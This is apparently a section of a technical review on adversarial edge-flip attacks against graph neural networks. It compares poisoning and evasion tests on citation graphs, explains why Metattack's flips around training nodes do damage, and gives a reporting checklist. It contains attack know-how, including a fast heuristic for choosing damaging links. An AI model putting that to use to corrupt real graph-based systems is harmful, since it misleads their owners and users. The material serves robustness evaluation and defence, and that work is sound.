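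The 2026 certificate by Gosch, Chen and colleagues covers an ensemble trained on separate parts of the data. A simple voting scheme shows the benefit and the drawback of this separation. Suppose each pair of nodes belongs to only one part, and each model trains and predicts using only the links in its own part. One flip can then change at most one vote. If 35 of 50 models choose the right topic for a paper and 15 choose another, nine flips can at worst make the result 26 to 24, so the prediction is safe against any nine flips.

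A 5% budget on Cora-ML allows 399 flips. Guaranteeing a prediction against all of them would take a lead of 799 votes, and so at least 799 models. Each would have about ten of the graph's 7,981 links, making it close to a model with no edges. More refined certificates can do better than this simple count, but the count shows why a guarantee against a few flips is hard to compare with an attack that makes hundreds.

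Some papers prove a weaker property that a reader could mistake for a certificate. *When Witnesses Defend* (Arafat, Basu and colleagues, 2024) adds a description of the graph's overall shape to a GNN's input and proves that a limited number of changes to the graph can change this description only by a limited amount. The theorem bounds this one input to the classifier but not the classifier's output, so a small change in the description could still change a prediction, and the theorem doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy after poisoning.

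### Checklist for a report

- **Graph.** Give the exact name, the number of nodes and edges, and the source of the features, and say whether the test used the whole graph or its largest component.
- **Split.** Give the shares of training, validation and test nodes and the number of random splits. Say whether the attacker and the victim used the same labelled nodes.
- **Attack.** Name the loss and say whether the gradient was exact or approximate. Include the surrogate's optimiser, learning rate, momentum and number of steps, and any limits on degrees.
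- **Knowledge.** List what the attacker saw, including any test labels, instead of relying on "gray-box" or "black-box".
- **Budget.** State it both as a percentage and as a number of flips, and test several budgets, not just one.
- **Victim.** Describe the architecture, the settings and how the tester chose them, the stopping rule, and any processing of the graph before training. Tune the undefended GCN as carefully as the defence.
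- **Results.** Put clean and poisoned accuracy side by side and give the loss in percentage points. Show the variation between splits separately from the variation between training runs on the same poisoned graph.
- **Reference lines.** Include DICE at the same budgets and an edge-free model with the same features and labels.
- **Defences.** Attack the defence with at least one method designed around it, and report the lowest accuracy from any attack.
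- **Wording.** Write that accuracy under attack is "at most" the measured value. Reserve "guaranteed" for a certificate, and name the model and the number of flips it covers.

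## Separating damage to training from damage at prediction time

In transductive learning, the model trains on the poisoned graph and then labels the remaining nodes of that same graph. Bad links can lead the model to the wrong weights during training, and at prediction time they can also mix unrelated words into the papers it has to label. A single accuracy figure combines both effects. Removing the bad links is enough to repair damage that arises at prediction time, but if the damage arises in training, the owner also has to retrain the model.

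### The four-cell test

A tester can separate the two kinds of damage by training one model on the clean graph and another on the poisoned graph, then evaluating each on both graphs. Zügner and Günnemann did this on Cora-ML after Metattack had changed 25% of the edges, or about 2,000 flips. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Graph at prediction | Weights from the clean graph | Weights from the poisoned graph |
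|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85 | 52 |
| Poisoned | 83 | 49 |

An ordinary poisoning test compares only the 85% with the 49%, a loss of 36 points. In the other two cells, the loss is 2 points when only the graph is poisoned and 33 points when only the weights are. Cleaning the graph after training would therefore recover only 3 of the 36 points.

Zügner and Günnemann conclude that the attack works by "derailing" training. The experiment uses only one graph, at five times the usual budget, and they give no confidence intervals for the four figures, but a gap of 30 points is far too large to be noise. The result also fits two other findings. Metattack has almost no effect when its gradient does not account for training, and on Citeseer nearly all of its flips touch a labelled node.

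If the same preference holds on Cora-ML at this budget, and most flips join a labelled paper to an unlabelled one, the average labelled paper would have about seven links changed, more than the 5.68 links an average paper starts with. The average unlabelled paper would have only about 0.8 links changed. The attack would therefore greatly alter the neighbourhoods of the training examples, while most of the papers the model has to label would keep most of their neighbours.

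In the earlier three-node example, two attacks with the same poisoning result have opposite four-cell tables. With one training step, adding either link 1–3 or link 2–3 raises node 2's loss from 0.125 to 0.405. The table gives that loss for each combination of weights and graph, where "new" means after adding the link or links.

| Added | Old weights, old graph | Old weights, new graph | New weights, old graph | New weights, new graph |
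|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link 1–3 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Link 2–3 | 0.125 | 0.405 | 0.125 | 0.405 |
| Both links | 0.125 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.480 |

Link 1–3 does all its damage through the weights, and link 2–3 does all its damage at prediction time. In the last row, each effect alone adds 0.28 to the loss, but together they add only 0.355. Whichever effect is counted first accounts for 0.28, which leaves 0.075 for the other. Publishing all four numbers is therefore better than saying that some percentage of the damage "comes from training". On Cora-ML the order hardly matters, because the two separate losses add up to 35 points and the combined loss is 36.

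### Running the test

The test needs two more evaluations per pair of models but no additional training, since any poisoning experiment already trains one model on each graph. Both models in a pair should use the same split and random seed, and the tester should average each cell over several pairs.

The test can fail without raising an error if the code caches the normalised matrix $\hat A$. PyTorch Geometric, a common library for GNNs, has an option that stores $\hat A$ the first time a GCN layer runs and reuses it afterwards. With that option on, the model keeps using its training graph whatever graph the tester supplies, so the two rows of the table will be identical. Identical rows are therefore a reason to check the code before drawing any conclusion about robustness.

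A defence that filters edges before training should apply the same filter to whichever graph it receives at prediction time. In other models, the weights are harder to separate from the input graph. ProGNN replaces the supplied graph with one it learned during training, so the tester has to decide whether the learned graph belongs with the weights or with the input. DeepWalk learns its node representations from one particular graph, so the tester has to learn them again for any other graph.

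### Why clean weights can still be fragile

The 83% in the table shows that a trained GCN withstands the 2,000 edge changes Metattack chose for their effect on a model that had not yet been trained. An evasion attacker would choose different changes, and the GCN might not withstand those.

When Mujkanovic and colleagues compared global attacks, PGD was almost always the strongest evasion attack, while Metattack and Meta-PGD, their strongest poisoning attacks, were unsuited to evasion. Metattack's edges therefore do little damage to a model with clean weights, as one would expect of edges chosen to damage training.

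In *Poisoning × Evasion*, an evasion attack, which chooses edges against fixed weights, lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 78% to 41% with a budget of 5%. Metattack's edges, with a budget of 25%, had lowered the accuracy of weights trained on the clean graph by only 2 points, though on a different version of Cora and a much larger test set. A full diagnosis therefore needs two four-cell tables, one with edges from a poisoning attack and one with edges from an evasion attack.

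### Evasion and poisoning at the same budget

*Poisoning × Evasion* compares poisoning and evasion attacks in both learning settings. Both attacks use PR-BCD, and the poisoning attack also takes its gradient through training. The training set has 20 labelled nodes per class, and the test set has 10% of all nodes. The table gives a GCN's mean accuracy (%) over ten runs at a 5% budget.

| Graph and setting | Clean | Evasion | Poisoning |
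|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, transductive | 78 | 41 | 46 |
| Cora, inductive | 75 | 42 | 68 |
| Citeseer, transductive | 68 | 41 | 40 |
| Citeseer, inductive | 67 | 41 | 62 |
| PubMed, transductive | 78 | 41 | 12 |

Evasion does about the same damage whether or not the test nodes are in the graph during training, because a plain GCN computes its training loss only on the labelled nodes and so learns similar weights either way. Poisoning does much more damage when the test nodes are present during training, lowering accuracy on Cora by 32 points, compared with 7 when they are absent.

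The same pattern appears in GAT, APPNP and GPRGNN. APPNP classifies every node from its own features and then spreads the results over the graph with fixed weights, while GPRGNN learns how much weight to give neighbours at each distance. Across these three models and the GCN, on Cora and Citeseer, poisoning lowers accuracy by an average of 23 points in the transductive setting and 7 in the inductive one. Evasion lowers it by an average of 34 and 33 points, respectively.

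Damage at prediction time explains only part of the 16-point gap between the settings. An inductive poisoning attacker cannot change the links of nodes that have not arrived yet, so they cannot directly alter the predictions for those nodes. They also cannot include those nodes in the loss, so they have to choose flips that harm the model on other nodes and hope that the harm carries over. A four-cell test on the transductive graphs would separate these two effects.

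The results also seem to contradict the four-cell test on Cora-ML, where nearly all the damage came through the weights. The size of the test set probably explains much of the difference. *Poisoning × Evasion* lists 10,556 edges for Cora, which counts every link in both directions. If the budget is 5% of the actual links, the attacker has 264 flips for 271 test nodes, or about one each. If it is 5% of the listed number, the attacker has about two each. Either way, the attacker can damage many test nodes' neighbourhoods directly. In the usual Metattack experiments, 90% of the nodes are test nodes, so a 5% budget on Cora-ML gives the attacker only one flip for every six test nodes. The attacker can affect the rest only by changing the shared weights.

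An experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. With the budget fixed at 5%, a GCN's accuracy fell to zero under every attack when the test set was very small. As the test set grew, evasion became much weaker on all three graphs, while poisoning weakened less, especially on PubMed. Whether evasion or poisoning looks more dangerous therefore depends partly on the size of the test set.

The number of labelled nodes also matters. PubMed has three classes, so only 60 of its 19,717 papers have labels in these experiments. A 5% budget of 2,216 flips is 37 per labelled paper, compared with about two on Cora and Citeseer. The remaining 12% accuracy is well below the 33% expected from random guessing among three classes, so the GCN must have learned something systematically wrong. The attack may have surrounded the labelled papers of one class with papers from another, so that the GCN learned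 to attach the wrong label to each topic's words. Wu and colleagues found that Metattack, at the same percentage budget, left a GCN with 78% accuracy on PubMed.

When poisoning doesn't lower a model's accuracy, a tester should rule out numerical problems in the attack before crediting the defence. RGCN, a defence that represents each node by a probability distribution and gives less weight to uncertain features, had an accuracy of 74% on Cora both before and after poisoning, but evasion lowered it to 44%. The defence may protect training, or the poisoning attack may have failed to find useful gradients. Mujkanovic and colleagues had to raise a small constant in RGCN from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-2}$ during the attack to keep the calculation stable when they unrolled its training.

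### Attacks at both stages

An attacker with lasting access to a graph, such as a group that controls many accounts on a social network, could change it before training and again afterwards. *Poisoning × Evasion* calls this a symbiotic attack. The attacker chooses a training graph $G'$ while taking into account the evasion attack that will follow:

$$\max_{G'\in\Phi(G)}\mathcal L\big(f_{\theta^*}(G'')\big),\qquad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(G')\big),\qquad G''=\arg\max_{\tilde G\in\Phi(G')}\mathcal L\big(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde G)\big).$$

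Here $\mathcal L$ is the classification loss that the attacker wants to raise, and $G''$ is the graph given to the model at prediction time. One budget covers both stages, and the experiments split it equally between them.

The paper approximates this problem in two ways. The sequential attack uses half the budget to poison the graph before the model trains and the other half for evasion afterwards. The joint attack runs a trial evasion attack in every round of the poisoning search and measures the poisoning loss on the resulting graph. This favours poisoned graphs that leave the model easy to attack later, but it takes more computation. For each model and graph, the main results give the more damaging of the two attacks.

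| GCN accuracy at 5% (%) | Evasion only | Poisoning only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, transductive | 41 | 46 | 35 |
| Cora, inductive | 42 | 68 | 30 |
| Citeseer, transductive | 41 | 40 | 38 |
| Citeseer, inductive | 41 | 62 | 33 |
| PubMed, transductive | 41 | 12 | 3 |

In the most informative result, the inductive one on Cora, poisoning alone lowers accuracy by only 7 points, yet moving half of the evasion budget into poisoning makes the combined attack 12 points stronger than evasion alone. The poisoned weights must therefore have a weakness that does not show up as lost accuracy. *Poisoning × Evasion* suggests that poisoning shrinks the margins of nodes that the model still classifies correctly, so later changes can more easily make the model misclassify them. A four-cell test would miss this because it counts only the predictions that are already wrong. The tester can look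 for it by recording the margins in each cell, or by running the same evasion attack against the clean and the poisoned weights.

The combined attack beat poisoning alone in every comparison, but it did not always beat evasion. Against a GAT on inductive Citeseer, evasion reduced accuracy to 37%, while the combined attack reduced it only to 56%. An attacker who could divide the budget freely would never do worse than evasion, because they could use all of it for evasion. Results like this come from the fixed equal split or from a weak search, so they do not show that the GAT resists combined attacks.

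### A defender who remembers the clean graph

Gosch and colleagues' 2023 work on adversarial training describes a deeper problem with the transductive evasion test. The model trains on a clean graph that already contains all the test nodes and their links. The attacker then changes the links, and the model is tested on the same nodes in the changed graph. The defender already has the clean graph, so they have no reason to look at the changed one.

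The construction is simple. Take any trained GNN $f$ and store the clean graph $G$ with it. Define a new model $\tilde f$ that discards whatever graph it receives and applies $f$ to the stored one, so that

$$\tilde f(G')=f(G)\quad\text{for every }G'\in\Phi(G).$$

The new model has the same accuracy as $f$ on the clean graph, keeps that accuracy under every attack, and requires no change to the training.

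Gosch and colleagues also prove that this trick is the best possible defence. Let $\mathrm{err}(f,G)$ be the number of test nodes that $f$ misclassifies on $G$, and let $f^*$ be the GNN with the fewest errors on the clean graph. The clean graph is one of the graphs that the attacker may choose, so for any GNN $f$,

$$\max_{G'\in\Phi(G)}\mathrm{err}(f,G')\;\ge\;\mathrm{err}(f,G)\;\ge\;\mathrm{err}(f^*,G)=\max_{G'\in\Phi(G)}\mathrm{err}(\tilde f^*,G').$$

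No GNN can have a lower worst-case error than the best ordinary GNN with a memory attached, so the best defence in this setting is already known and trivial. The defender could even discard the model and keep only a list of its predictions.

The trick fails when new nodes arrive. A stored graph has no entry for a paper published last week, and a model that ignores all changes would ignore that paper's genuine citations along with the malicious ones. Gosch and colleagues point out that transductive evasion is, strictly speaking, inductive learning in which every change is malicious. Robustness at prediction time is a nontrivial problem only when genuine changes are mixed with malicious ones.

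Remembering the training graph still helps a defender somewhat in the inductive setting, because the defender can undo any change to a link between two nodes that were both in that graph. Akhondzadeh and colleagues cite this argument as their reason for testing EvA inductively, and they accordingly restrict its targeted search to pairs that include at least one of the nodes under attack.

Memorisation also fails against poisoning, but for a different reason. The attacker changes the graph before the defender first sees it, so the defender can only store the poisoned graph, which preserves the attack. Adversarial training has the same difficulty. It trains the model on graphs altered by an attack, with new alterations in each round, so that the model learns to predict correctly on all graphs close to the original. Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that if the original is already poisoned, this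 defence makes the model's predictions consistent across graphs close to the poisoned one and may even reinforce the poisoning.

Transductive evasion is still a useful measurement for a plain GCN, which does not store the training graph. In the comparison above, the GCN's accuracy under evasion was almost the same in both settings. The clean-weights column of the four-cell table is also a transductive evasion test, and it remains a sound way to find out where the damage arises. However, it is unreliable for ranking defences, because a defence can score well by memorizing the graph it was trained on.

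### How self-training leaked the clean graph

No published defence stores the graph and swaps it back in, but Gosch and colleagues found that earlier work on adversarial training had partly relied on a similar effect by accident. Information about the clean graph leaked through self-training. An ordinary model first trains on the labelled nodes of the clean graph and predicts a label for every other node. A new model then trains on all the nodes, using the known labels where they exist and these pseudo-labels for the rest, which in the transductive setting include the test nodes.

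When self-training is combined with adversarial training, the new model learns to reproduce, on a perturbed graph, the predictions that the old model made on the clean graph. These pseudo-labels are what a GNN would predict for each test node without the perturbation, and the new model can memorize them.

To separate the effects of adversarial training and self-training, Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora in four ways: normally, with adversarial training, with self-training, and with both. The adversarial training used PGD to change 10% of the edges. Most of the gain in accuracy under attack came from self-training. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could even make the model less robust. They report the same pattern for other models, graphs and attack strengths.

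They then pushed the leak to its limit with GPRGNN, which computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k \hat A^k H\Big),$$

where $H$ contains the output of an ordinary neural network for each node's own features, and the model learns the coefficients $\gamma_k$. If training sets $\gamma_0$ to 1 and the rest to zero, the graph drops out of the formula. Gosch and colleagues trained this model on pseudo-labels against an adversary who could change as many edges as the graph contained. Its accuracy on Cora then stayed almost constant under severe attacks, while that of a GCN trained in the same way fell rapidly. A GCN always mixes in its neighbours, but GPRGNN can learn to ignore them and match each paper's words to the pseudo-label it saw in training.

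GPRGNN had learned something close to the stored list of predictions. The attacks changed only links, so every test paper still had exactly the words that the model had memorised, and the test could not distinguish memorisation from real robustness.

A test of a defence against poisoning can have the same leak if its steps run in the wrong order. A defence that uses pseudo-labels must compute them on the poisoned graph. If a script computes them before applying the attack, the defender gets information about the clean graph that no real victim of poisoning would have. Any other input computed from the clean links, such as a node representation from random walks, causes the same problem. The pseudo-labels in Meta-Self do not, because they are used by the attacker, who is assumed to have seen the clean graph.

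### The case against poisoning tests

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, study attackers who add new nodes to a graph instead of changing existing links. They test evasion in the inductive setting, partly because they think poisoning is a less well-defined test.

An attack is interesting only if the changes could go unnoticed, but nobody has a good definition of "unnoticed" for graphs. People can still recognise an image after a small change to its pixels. The usual rule for graphs, that the degree distribution should barely change, doesn't ensure that a graph keeps its meaning. In a citation network, for example, shuffling all the papers' words among the nodes would leave every degree the same but completely change what the graph means. Without a better rule, an attacker can take shortcuts such as linking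 medical papers to linguistics papers, which rarely happens in a real citation network.

In an evasion test, the defender has a clean training graph to compare incoming data with. Chen and colleagues argue that a poisoning victim, who has no clean graph, cannot tell how much of the graph is poisoned or whether the labels still correspond to the data.

A perfect fit to the training labels does not show that a graph is free of poisoning either. Chen and colleagues replaced the labels of a growing share of Cora's papers with random ones and trained a two-layer GCN with 16 hidden units for 1,000 rounds. Even when all the labels were random, accuracy on the training papers reached nearly 100%, so a GCN can evidently fit labels that have nothing to do with the papers. Chen and colleagues add that practitioners are unlikely to train on such heavily corrupted data.

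The experiment is convincing on the narrow point about training accuracy, but the result is not surprising. Cora has 1,433 word features, far more than the number of labelled papers in the usual splits, so even a linear model can often fit arbitrary labels. The experiment also corrupts the labels, which Metattack leaves unchanged.

That difference gives the victim of an edge attack a check that the argument leaves out. The known labels are still correct, so the victim can hold some labelled papers out of training and measure accuracy on them. In the four-cell test on Cora-ML, the model trained on the poisoned graph labelled only 49% of the unlabelled papers correctly. A similar failure would show up on the held-out papers, and an ordinary classifier trained on the words alone would probably do better than the GNN. The victim would then know that the links were not helping, even if they did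 not know which ones were bad. The check is much less reliable at small attack budgets, where a drop of a few points could easily be chance.

Chen and colleagues therefore make a better case against large poisoning budgets than against poisoning tests in general. Their complaint about shortcuts also applies to evasion, and most of their paper tries to fix the problem there. The memorisation argument against transductive evasion is stronger, because it shows that a perfect defence exists that teaches us nothing, and no comparable trick solves poisoning.

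### Reusing evasion edges as poison

An attacker can also poison a graph by transfer, reusing the edge changes from an evasion attack on fixed weights. Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack this way in 2018, and transfer is still the usual method for attacks on a single node. Mujkanovic and colleagues poisoned individual nodes only by transfer. Some of their edge changes came from a brute-force search that tries every flip around the target and its neighbours. In their global attacks, the meta-gradient almost always beat transfer, except when Metattack used Adam.

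Evasion edges work surprisingly well as poison, but Metattack's edges do little harm to a model with clean weights. The likely reason is that the two attacks change different parts of the graph. An evasion attack places its changes around the test nodes. In the transductive setting, those changes are still there after the victim model retrains, so they keep mixing the wrong words into the test nodes' representations, whatever the new weights are. Metattack places its changes around the labelled nodes, where they matter mostly during training.

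If this explanation is right, a four-cell table for transferred edges should show that the clean weights are much less accurate on the poisoned graph, while the poisoned weights are still fairly accurate on the clean graph. Transferred edges should also lose most of their effect in the inductive setting, where the attacker cannot change the test nodes' links before training.

The damage from transferred edges also depends partly on chance, because the attack targets one set of trained weights and the victim's training will end at another. The seed problem with ProGNN is an extreme case. Mujkanovic and colleagues found a smaller effect with a plain GCN on Cora-ML, where transferred edges also did more damage when the victim used the same seed as the attacked model.

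Transfer is worth running even where the meta-gradient does more damage, because it takes only one evasion attack with a margin loss and one more training run. It also helps check the main attack. If transferred edges do more damage than Metattack, something is probably wrong with Metattack's gradient, and the optimiser is the first thing to look at.

### Which test to run

Mujkanovic and colleagues regard poisoning as the natural test for transductive learning and evasion as the natural one for inductive learning. That is a good default, but the right choice depends on when the attacker has access and which nodes the model has to label.

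| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| How accurate are the labels if someone changed the graph before training? | Transductive poisoning |
| How much accuracy would return if the owner removed the bad links but kept the weights? | Poisoned weights on the clean graph |
| Will a model trained on a tampered graph mislabel nodes that arrive later? | Inductive poisoning |
| Will a model trained on clean data fail when new nodes arrive with hostile links? | Inductive evasion |
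| What can an attacker do with access before and after training? | Combined attack in the inductive setting |

A benchmark graph designed for transductive learning can also be used for the inductive tests. The tester removes the test nodes and all their links, trains on the remaining graph, and then puts them back.

A percentage budget may mean different things in different papers. Akhondzadeh and colleagues define it as a share of the links that touch the attacked nodes, whereas Metattack's budget is a share of all the links in the graph. If the attacked nodes are a random tenth of the graph, about 19% of the links touch them, so a 5% budget by Akhondzadeh and colleagues' definition is only about 1% by Metattack's. A fair comparison of an inductive evasion result with a transductive poisoning result would convert both budgets to a number of flips and then divide by the number of test nodes.

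## What the changed edges have in common

Metattack produces a list of several hundred edge flips, and a tester can look up which two papers each one affects. Zügner and Günnemann did this in 2019, hoping to find a pattern that would make the computationally intensive gradients unnecessary or help a defender detect the attack. They looked at the papers' classes, degrees and positions in the graph, but could not explain why the flips are so destructive. Later work has partly explained this.

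### The classes at each end

The table shows what Meta-Self changed on Cora-ML, as a percentage of all flips. The last column gives the estimated percentages for the same mix of additions and removals with the pairs chosen at random.

| Change | Meta-Self | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Add a link between different classes | 71.4 | at most 69.3 |
| Add a link within a class | 9.4 | at least 11.5 |
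| Remove a link within a class | 15.3 | about 15.4 |
| Remove a link between different classes | 3.9 | about 3.8 |

Eighty-seven percent of the flips either join papers of different classes or separate papers of the same class, which Zügner and Günnemann describe as what one would expect from homophily. Random flips would look almost the same. With seven classes, at most six sevenths of all pairs belong to different classes, and most random additions would join different classes too. Random removals would separate papers of the same class about 80% of the time, an estimate based on the share of same-class links in Cora reported by *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2021). A tester who finds that most added links join different classes has therefore learned very little until they compare the share with chance.

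Links between papers on different topics do harm whether or not the attacker favours them. For example, a paper might have five links, four of them to papers on its own topic. If the network takes a plain average over the paper and its neighbours, five of the six papers averaged, or 83%, share the topic. Adding a link to a paper on another topic lowers this share to 71% (five of seven), while removing a link to a paper on the same topic lowers it only to 80% (four of five). The addition therefore does over three times as much damage to this average as the removal, which may be why about 80% of Metattack's flips are additions. The attacker can also keep adding links, but soon runs out of links to remove.

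When a paper is labelled, diluting its average also distorts the weights the model uses to classify every paper. If a labelled paper on neural networks gains a link to one on genetic algorithms, the model learns to treat the second paper's words as evidence for the first paper's topic.

### What homophily predicts

Zhu and colleagues proved the homophily argument for a two-layer linear network with fixed weights, on a graph where every node has the same share of neighbours from its own class. If such a graph is homophilous, flipping one edge can raise the target node's loss only by reducing homophily. However, many flips that reduce homophily do not raise the loss.

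They tested the prediction with Nettack, allowing one flip per target. On Cora, PubMed and Citeseer, all 424 effective flips reduced homophily, and all but one were additions. Here the class pattern is far stronger than chance, which would have produced about 130 cross-class additions among the 150 flips on Cora.

The theorem covers evasion attacks on single nodes, so it does not directly apply to Metattack. On Cora-ML, 13% of Metattack's flips increase homophily, some perhaps because of wrong pseudo-labels. On FB100, a social network with little homophily, only half of Nettack's effective flips increased the mixing of true classes, but all of them increased the mixing of the classes that a GCN had predicted. A tester should therefore break down the flips by predicted class as well as by true class. But wrong predictions probably do not explain all of Metattack's same-class additions. If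 17% of the unlabelled papers have a wrong pseudo-label and the attacker links labelled papers to random papers pseudo-labelled as another class, only about 3% of the additions would join papers of the same class, but 12% do.

If averaging is the weakness, a model that keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbours' should lose less accuracy. Zhu and colleagues tested this with Metattack at a 20% budget. On Cora, a GCN, GraphSAGE and H2GCN all started with between 82% and 84% accuracy. The attack reduced the GCN to 32%, but GraphSAGE and H2GCN, which keep the features separate, fell only to 55% and 58%. The design does not always help. On Citeseer, GPRGNN, which Zhu and colleagues count among the models with this design, had 35% accuracy after the attack, while a GAT without it had 48%.

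These results are more useful for comparing models than as absolute figures. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense From a Data Distribution Perspective*, report that a GCN kept 60% accuracy under Metattack on the same version of Cora, with the same budget and the same proportions of training and test nodes.

### Where the changes fall

Mixing classes is not enough to make an attack as harmful as Metattack. DICE uses all the true labels and every flip it makes reduces homophily, yet it does far less harm. One reason may be that about half its flips are removals. Another, according to Li and colleagues, is that DICE spreads its flips over the whole graph.

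On Cora at a 5% budget, 238 of Metattack's 253 flips joined a training node to a node outside the training set, 13 joined two training nodes, and only 2 joined two nodes outside it. Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern on Citeseer. Li and colleagues ask why changes of this kind do so much damage.

Their answer is that the attack makes training nodes unlike test nodes. For each node $i$ they define $\tilde x_i$ as the average of its own features and its neighbours', then measure the shift between the two sets as

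$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{train}}(\tilde x\mid y=c),\;p_{\text{test}}(\tilde x\mid y=c)\big),$$

where $C$ is the set of classes and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A model trained on one distribution does badly on the other. This would explain DICE's weakness, because changing the training and test neighbourhoods in the same way leaves them similar to each other.

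If this account is right, an attacker should concentrate on whichever set is smaller. Suppose every node has six links and the attacker adds 5% more, all between training nodes. If 10% of the nodes are in the training set, each training node gains three neighbours on average, but if half are, each gains only 0.6. For a simplified graph with two classes, equal degrees and normally distributed features, Li and colleagues prove that the shift grows as the training set shrinks.

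They tested the prediction by running Metattack on Cora at a 10% budget with training sets of different sizes. A score of 1 in the table means the attack's changes are as concentrated in that part of the graph as the original links are. The last column gives the drop in a GCN's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Share of nodes used for training | Two training nodes | One training node | No training nodes | Accuracy lost |
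|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.9 | 4.9 | 0.01 | 11.9 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 3.4 | 8.9 | 14.3 |

As predicted, the attack shifts to the test nodes when there are fewer of them than training nodes, and it does the least damage when the two sets are the same size. A tester who sees no preference for training nodes should therefore check how the nodes were split before looking for a bug in the code.

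In a second, more direct test of the cause, Li and colleagues took the links that Metattack had added or removed between training and test nodes and made each change affect only one end. The attack on Cora and Citeseer did more damage than the original when the changes affected only the training nodes, and much less when they affected only the test nodes. An attacker couldn't make such one-way changes in an ordinary undirected graph, but the results show that the harm comes mainly from what the changes do to the training nodes' neighbourhoods.

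Evidence from defences is weaker. GNNGuard and Jaccard (which removes links between papers with few words in common) did better when Li and colleagues restricted them to cleaning the links around training nodes. At a 10% budget on Cora, GNNGuard's accuracy rose from 74.9% to 78.5%. But the restriction also raised its accuracy on the clean graph by 4.1 points, so the gain under attack may simply come from leaving more good links alone.

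Li and colleagues also try to prove that additions cause a larger shift than removals. One condition of their theorem is that

$$\frac{\Delta k}{t(k+1)}\le 1-\ln 2\approx0.31,$$

where $\Delta$ is here the budget as a share of the links, $k$ the number of links per node and $t$ the share of nodes in the training set. They consider this condition generally satisfied, but on Cora, with a 5% budget and a 10% training share, the left side is 0.40. The theorem therefore does not cover one of the most common tests.

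Another experiment uses an artificial graph of 300 nodes in two classes, where every node is linked to all others of its class and to none of the other class. There are about as many links to remove as to add, yet at a 5% budget Metattack made 814 additions and 311 removals. The excess of additions therefore can't be explained just by most citation graphs having far more absent links than present ones. But a neighbourhood containing only one class stays that way after a removal, so the averaging argument alone would also imply more additions here.

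### Why location is not enough

Li and colleagues' own results show that location doesn't fully explain an attack's damage, since two attacks that change the same parts of the graph can do different amounts of harm. They ran Metattack on Cora at a 10% budget with and without the derivative through training. The "constant weights" rows use the first-order approximation.

| Attack | Two training nodes | One | None | GCN accuracy (%) |
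|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | – | – | – | 83.6 |
| Meta-Self | 60 | 442 | 3 | 71.6 |
| Meta-Train | 73 | 432 | 1 | 73.4 |
| Meta-Train, constant weights | 74 | 431 | 1 | 79.9 |
| Meta-Self, constant weights | 0 | 73 | 433 | 81.7 |

The two versions of Meta-Train put their flips in almost exactly the same parts of the graph, but one lowered the GCN's accuracy by 10.2 points and the other by 3.6. Most of that difference must come from which pairs of nodes the attack picks within those parts. Yoon and colleagues' results on Citeseer are consistent with this. EpoAtk, a variant of Metattack that adds an exploration step, made every flip at a labelled node but lowered a GCN's accuracy by only 0.9 points, while Metattack lowered it by 8.0.

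The table also explains why the two teams' results seem to conflict. Yoon and colleagues found that PGD, which does not differentiate through training, mostly joined unlabelled nodes, whereas in Li and colleagues' main results it mostly changed edges at training nodes. Without the training term, PGD changes edges around whichever nodes the attacker uses to measure the loss. When Li and colleagues switched PGD from the training loss to a loss on the unlabelled nodes, the share of its changes that touched no training node rose from almost zero to 74%.

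Li and colleagues' heuristic attack, from the same paper, is the best attempt to replace the gradient with a rule. It considers only nodes with fewer links than average. When the training set is the smaller one, it links training nodes at random to nodes of a different class, using predicted classes where the true ones are unknown. On Citeseer, it did about as much damage as Metattack, and more at low budgets. At a 5% budget, it took 0.06 seconds, while Metattack took 129.

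This result is hard to reconcile with the weak version of Meta-Train, which also focused on training nodes but chose its pairs by gradient. Perhaps, with constant weights, the gradient repeatedly selects pairs at training nodes that the surrogate already gets wrong, while random choice spreads the flips across more nodes. Counting the flips at each training node would test this. Until someone explains the difference, the heuristic is useful as a control. If Metattack does no more damage than random cross-class links at low-degree training nodes, its gradient contributes little.

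### Degree, distance and centrality

Zügner and Günnemann also looked at three properties that do not depend on class: degree, distance and edge betweenness, which measures how many of the graph's shortest paths run through a link. They compared the degrees of the papers that gained links with those of all papers, and the distance in steps between newly linked papers before the attack with the distance between all pairs. They found that the attack tended slightly to join papers that had few links and were further apart than average, but none of the three properties clearly separated the added links from the rest of the graph.

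The preference for low degrees arises because a GCN scales each link by both papers' degrees, so a new neighbour counts for more if both have few links. For a labelled paper with $\tilde d=4$ after the addition, a new neighbour with $\tilde d=2$ has a weight of 0.35, while one with $\tilde d=20$ has a weight of 0.11. Li and colleagues add that a paper with many neighbours has a more stable average, which makes it a poor target and a reliable neighbour. They tested its reliability as a neighbour by changing a GCN to give more weight to high-degree nodes. Under Metattack at 20% on Cora, the change raised accuracy from 60.3% to 69.6%, but it lowered accuracy on the clean graph by 0.8 points.

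Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, reach a different conclusion about degree, but for attacks that change node features instead of links. They remove the ReLU from a GCN with fixed weights and look for the feature change $\Delta X$ that moves its output the most. The answer is a formula:

$$\Delta X^*=\sqrt{\gamma}\;\frac{\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1}{\|\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1\|}\;w_1^{\top}.$$

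$\gamma$ limits the total squared size of the change, $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, and $w_1$ is the direction in feature space that the model's weights amplify most. Every node's features move in this direction, by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\tilde d}$. This pattern is optimal because mixing with $\hat A$ leaves it unchanged, whereas other patterns shrink as the changes at neighbouring nodes partly cancel out. "Separation" means that the first factor depends only on the graph and the second only on the weights.

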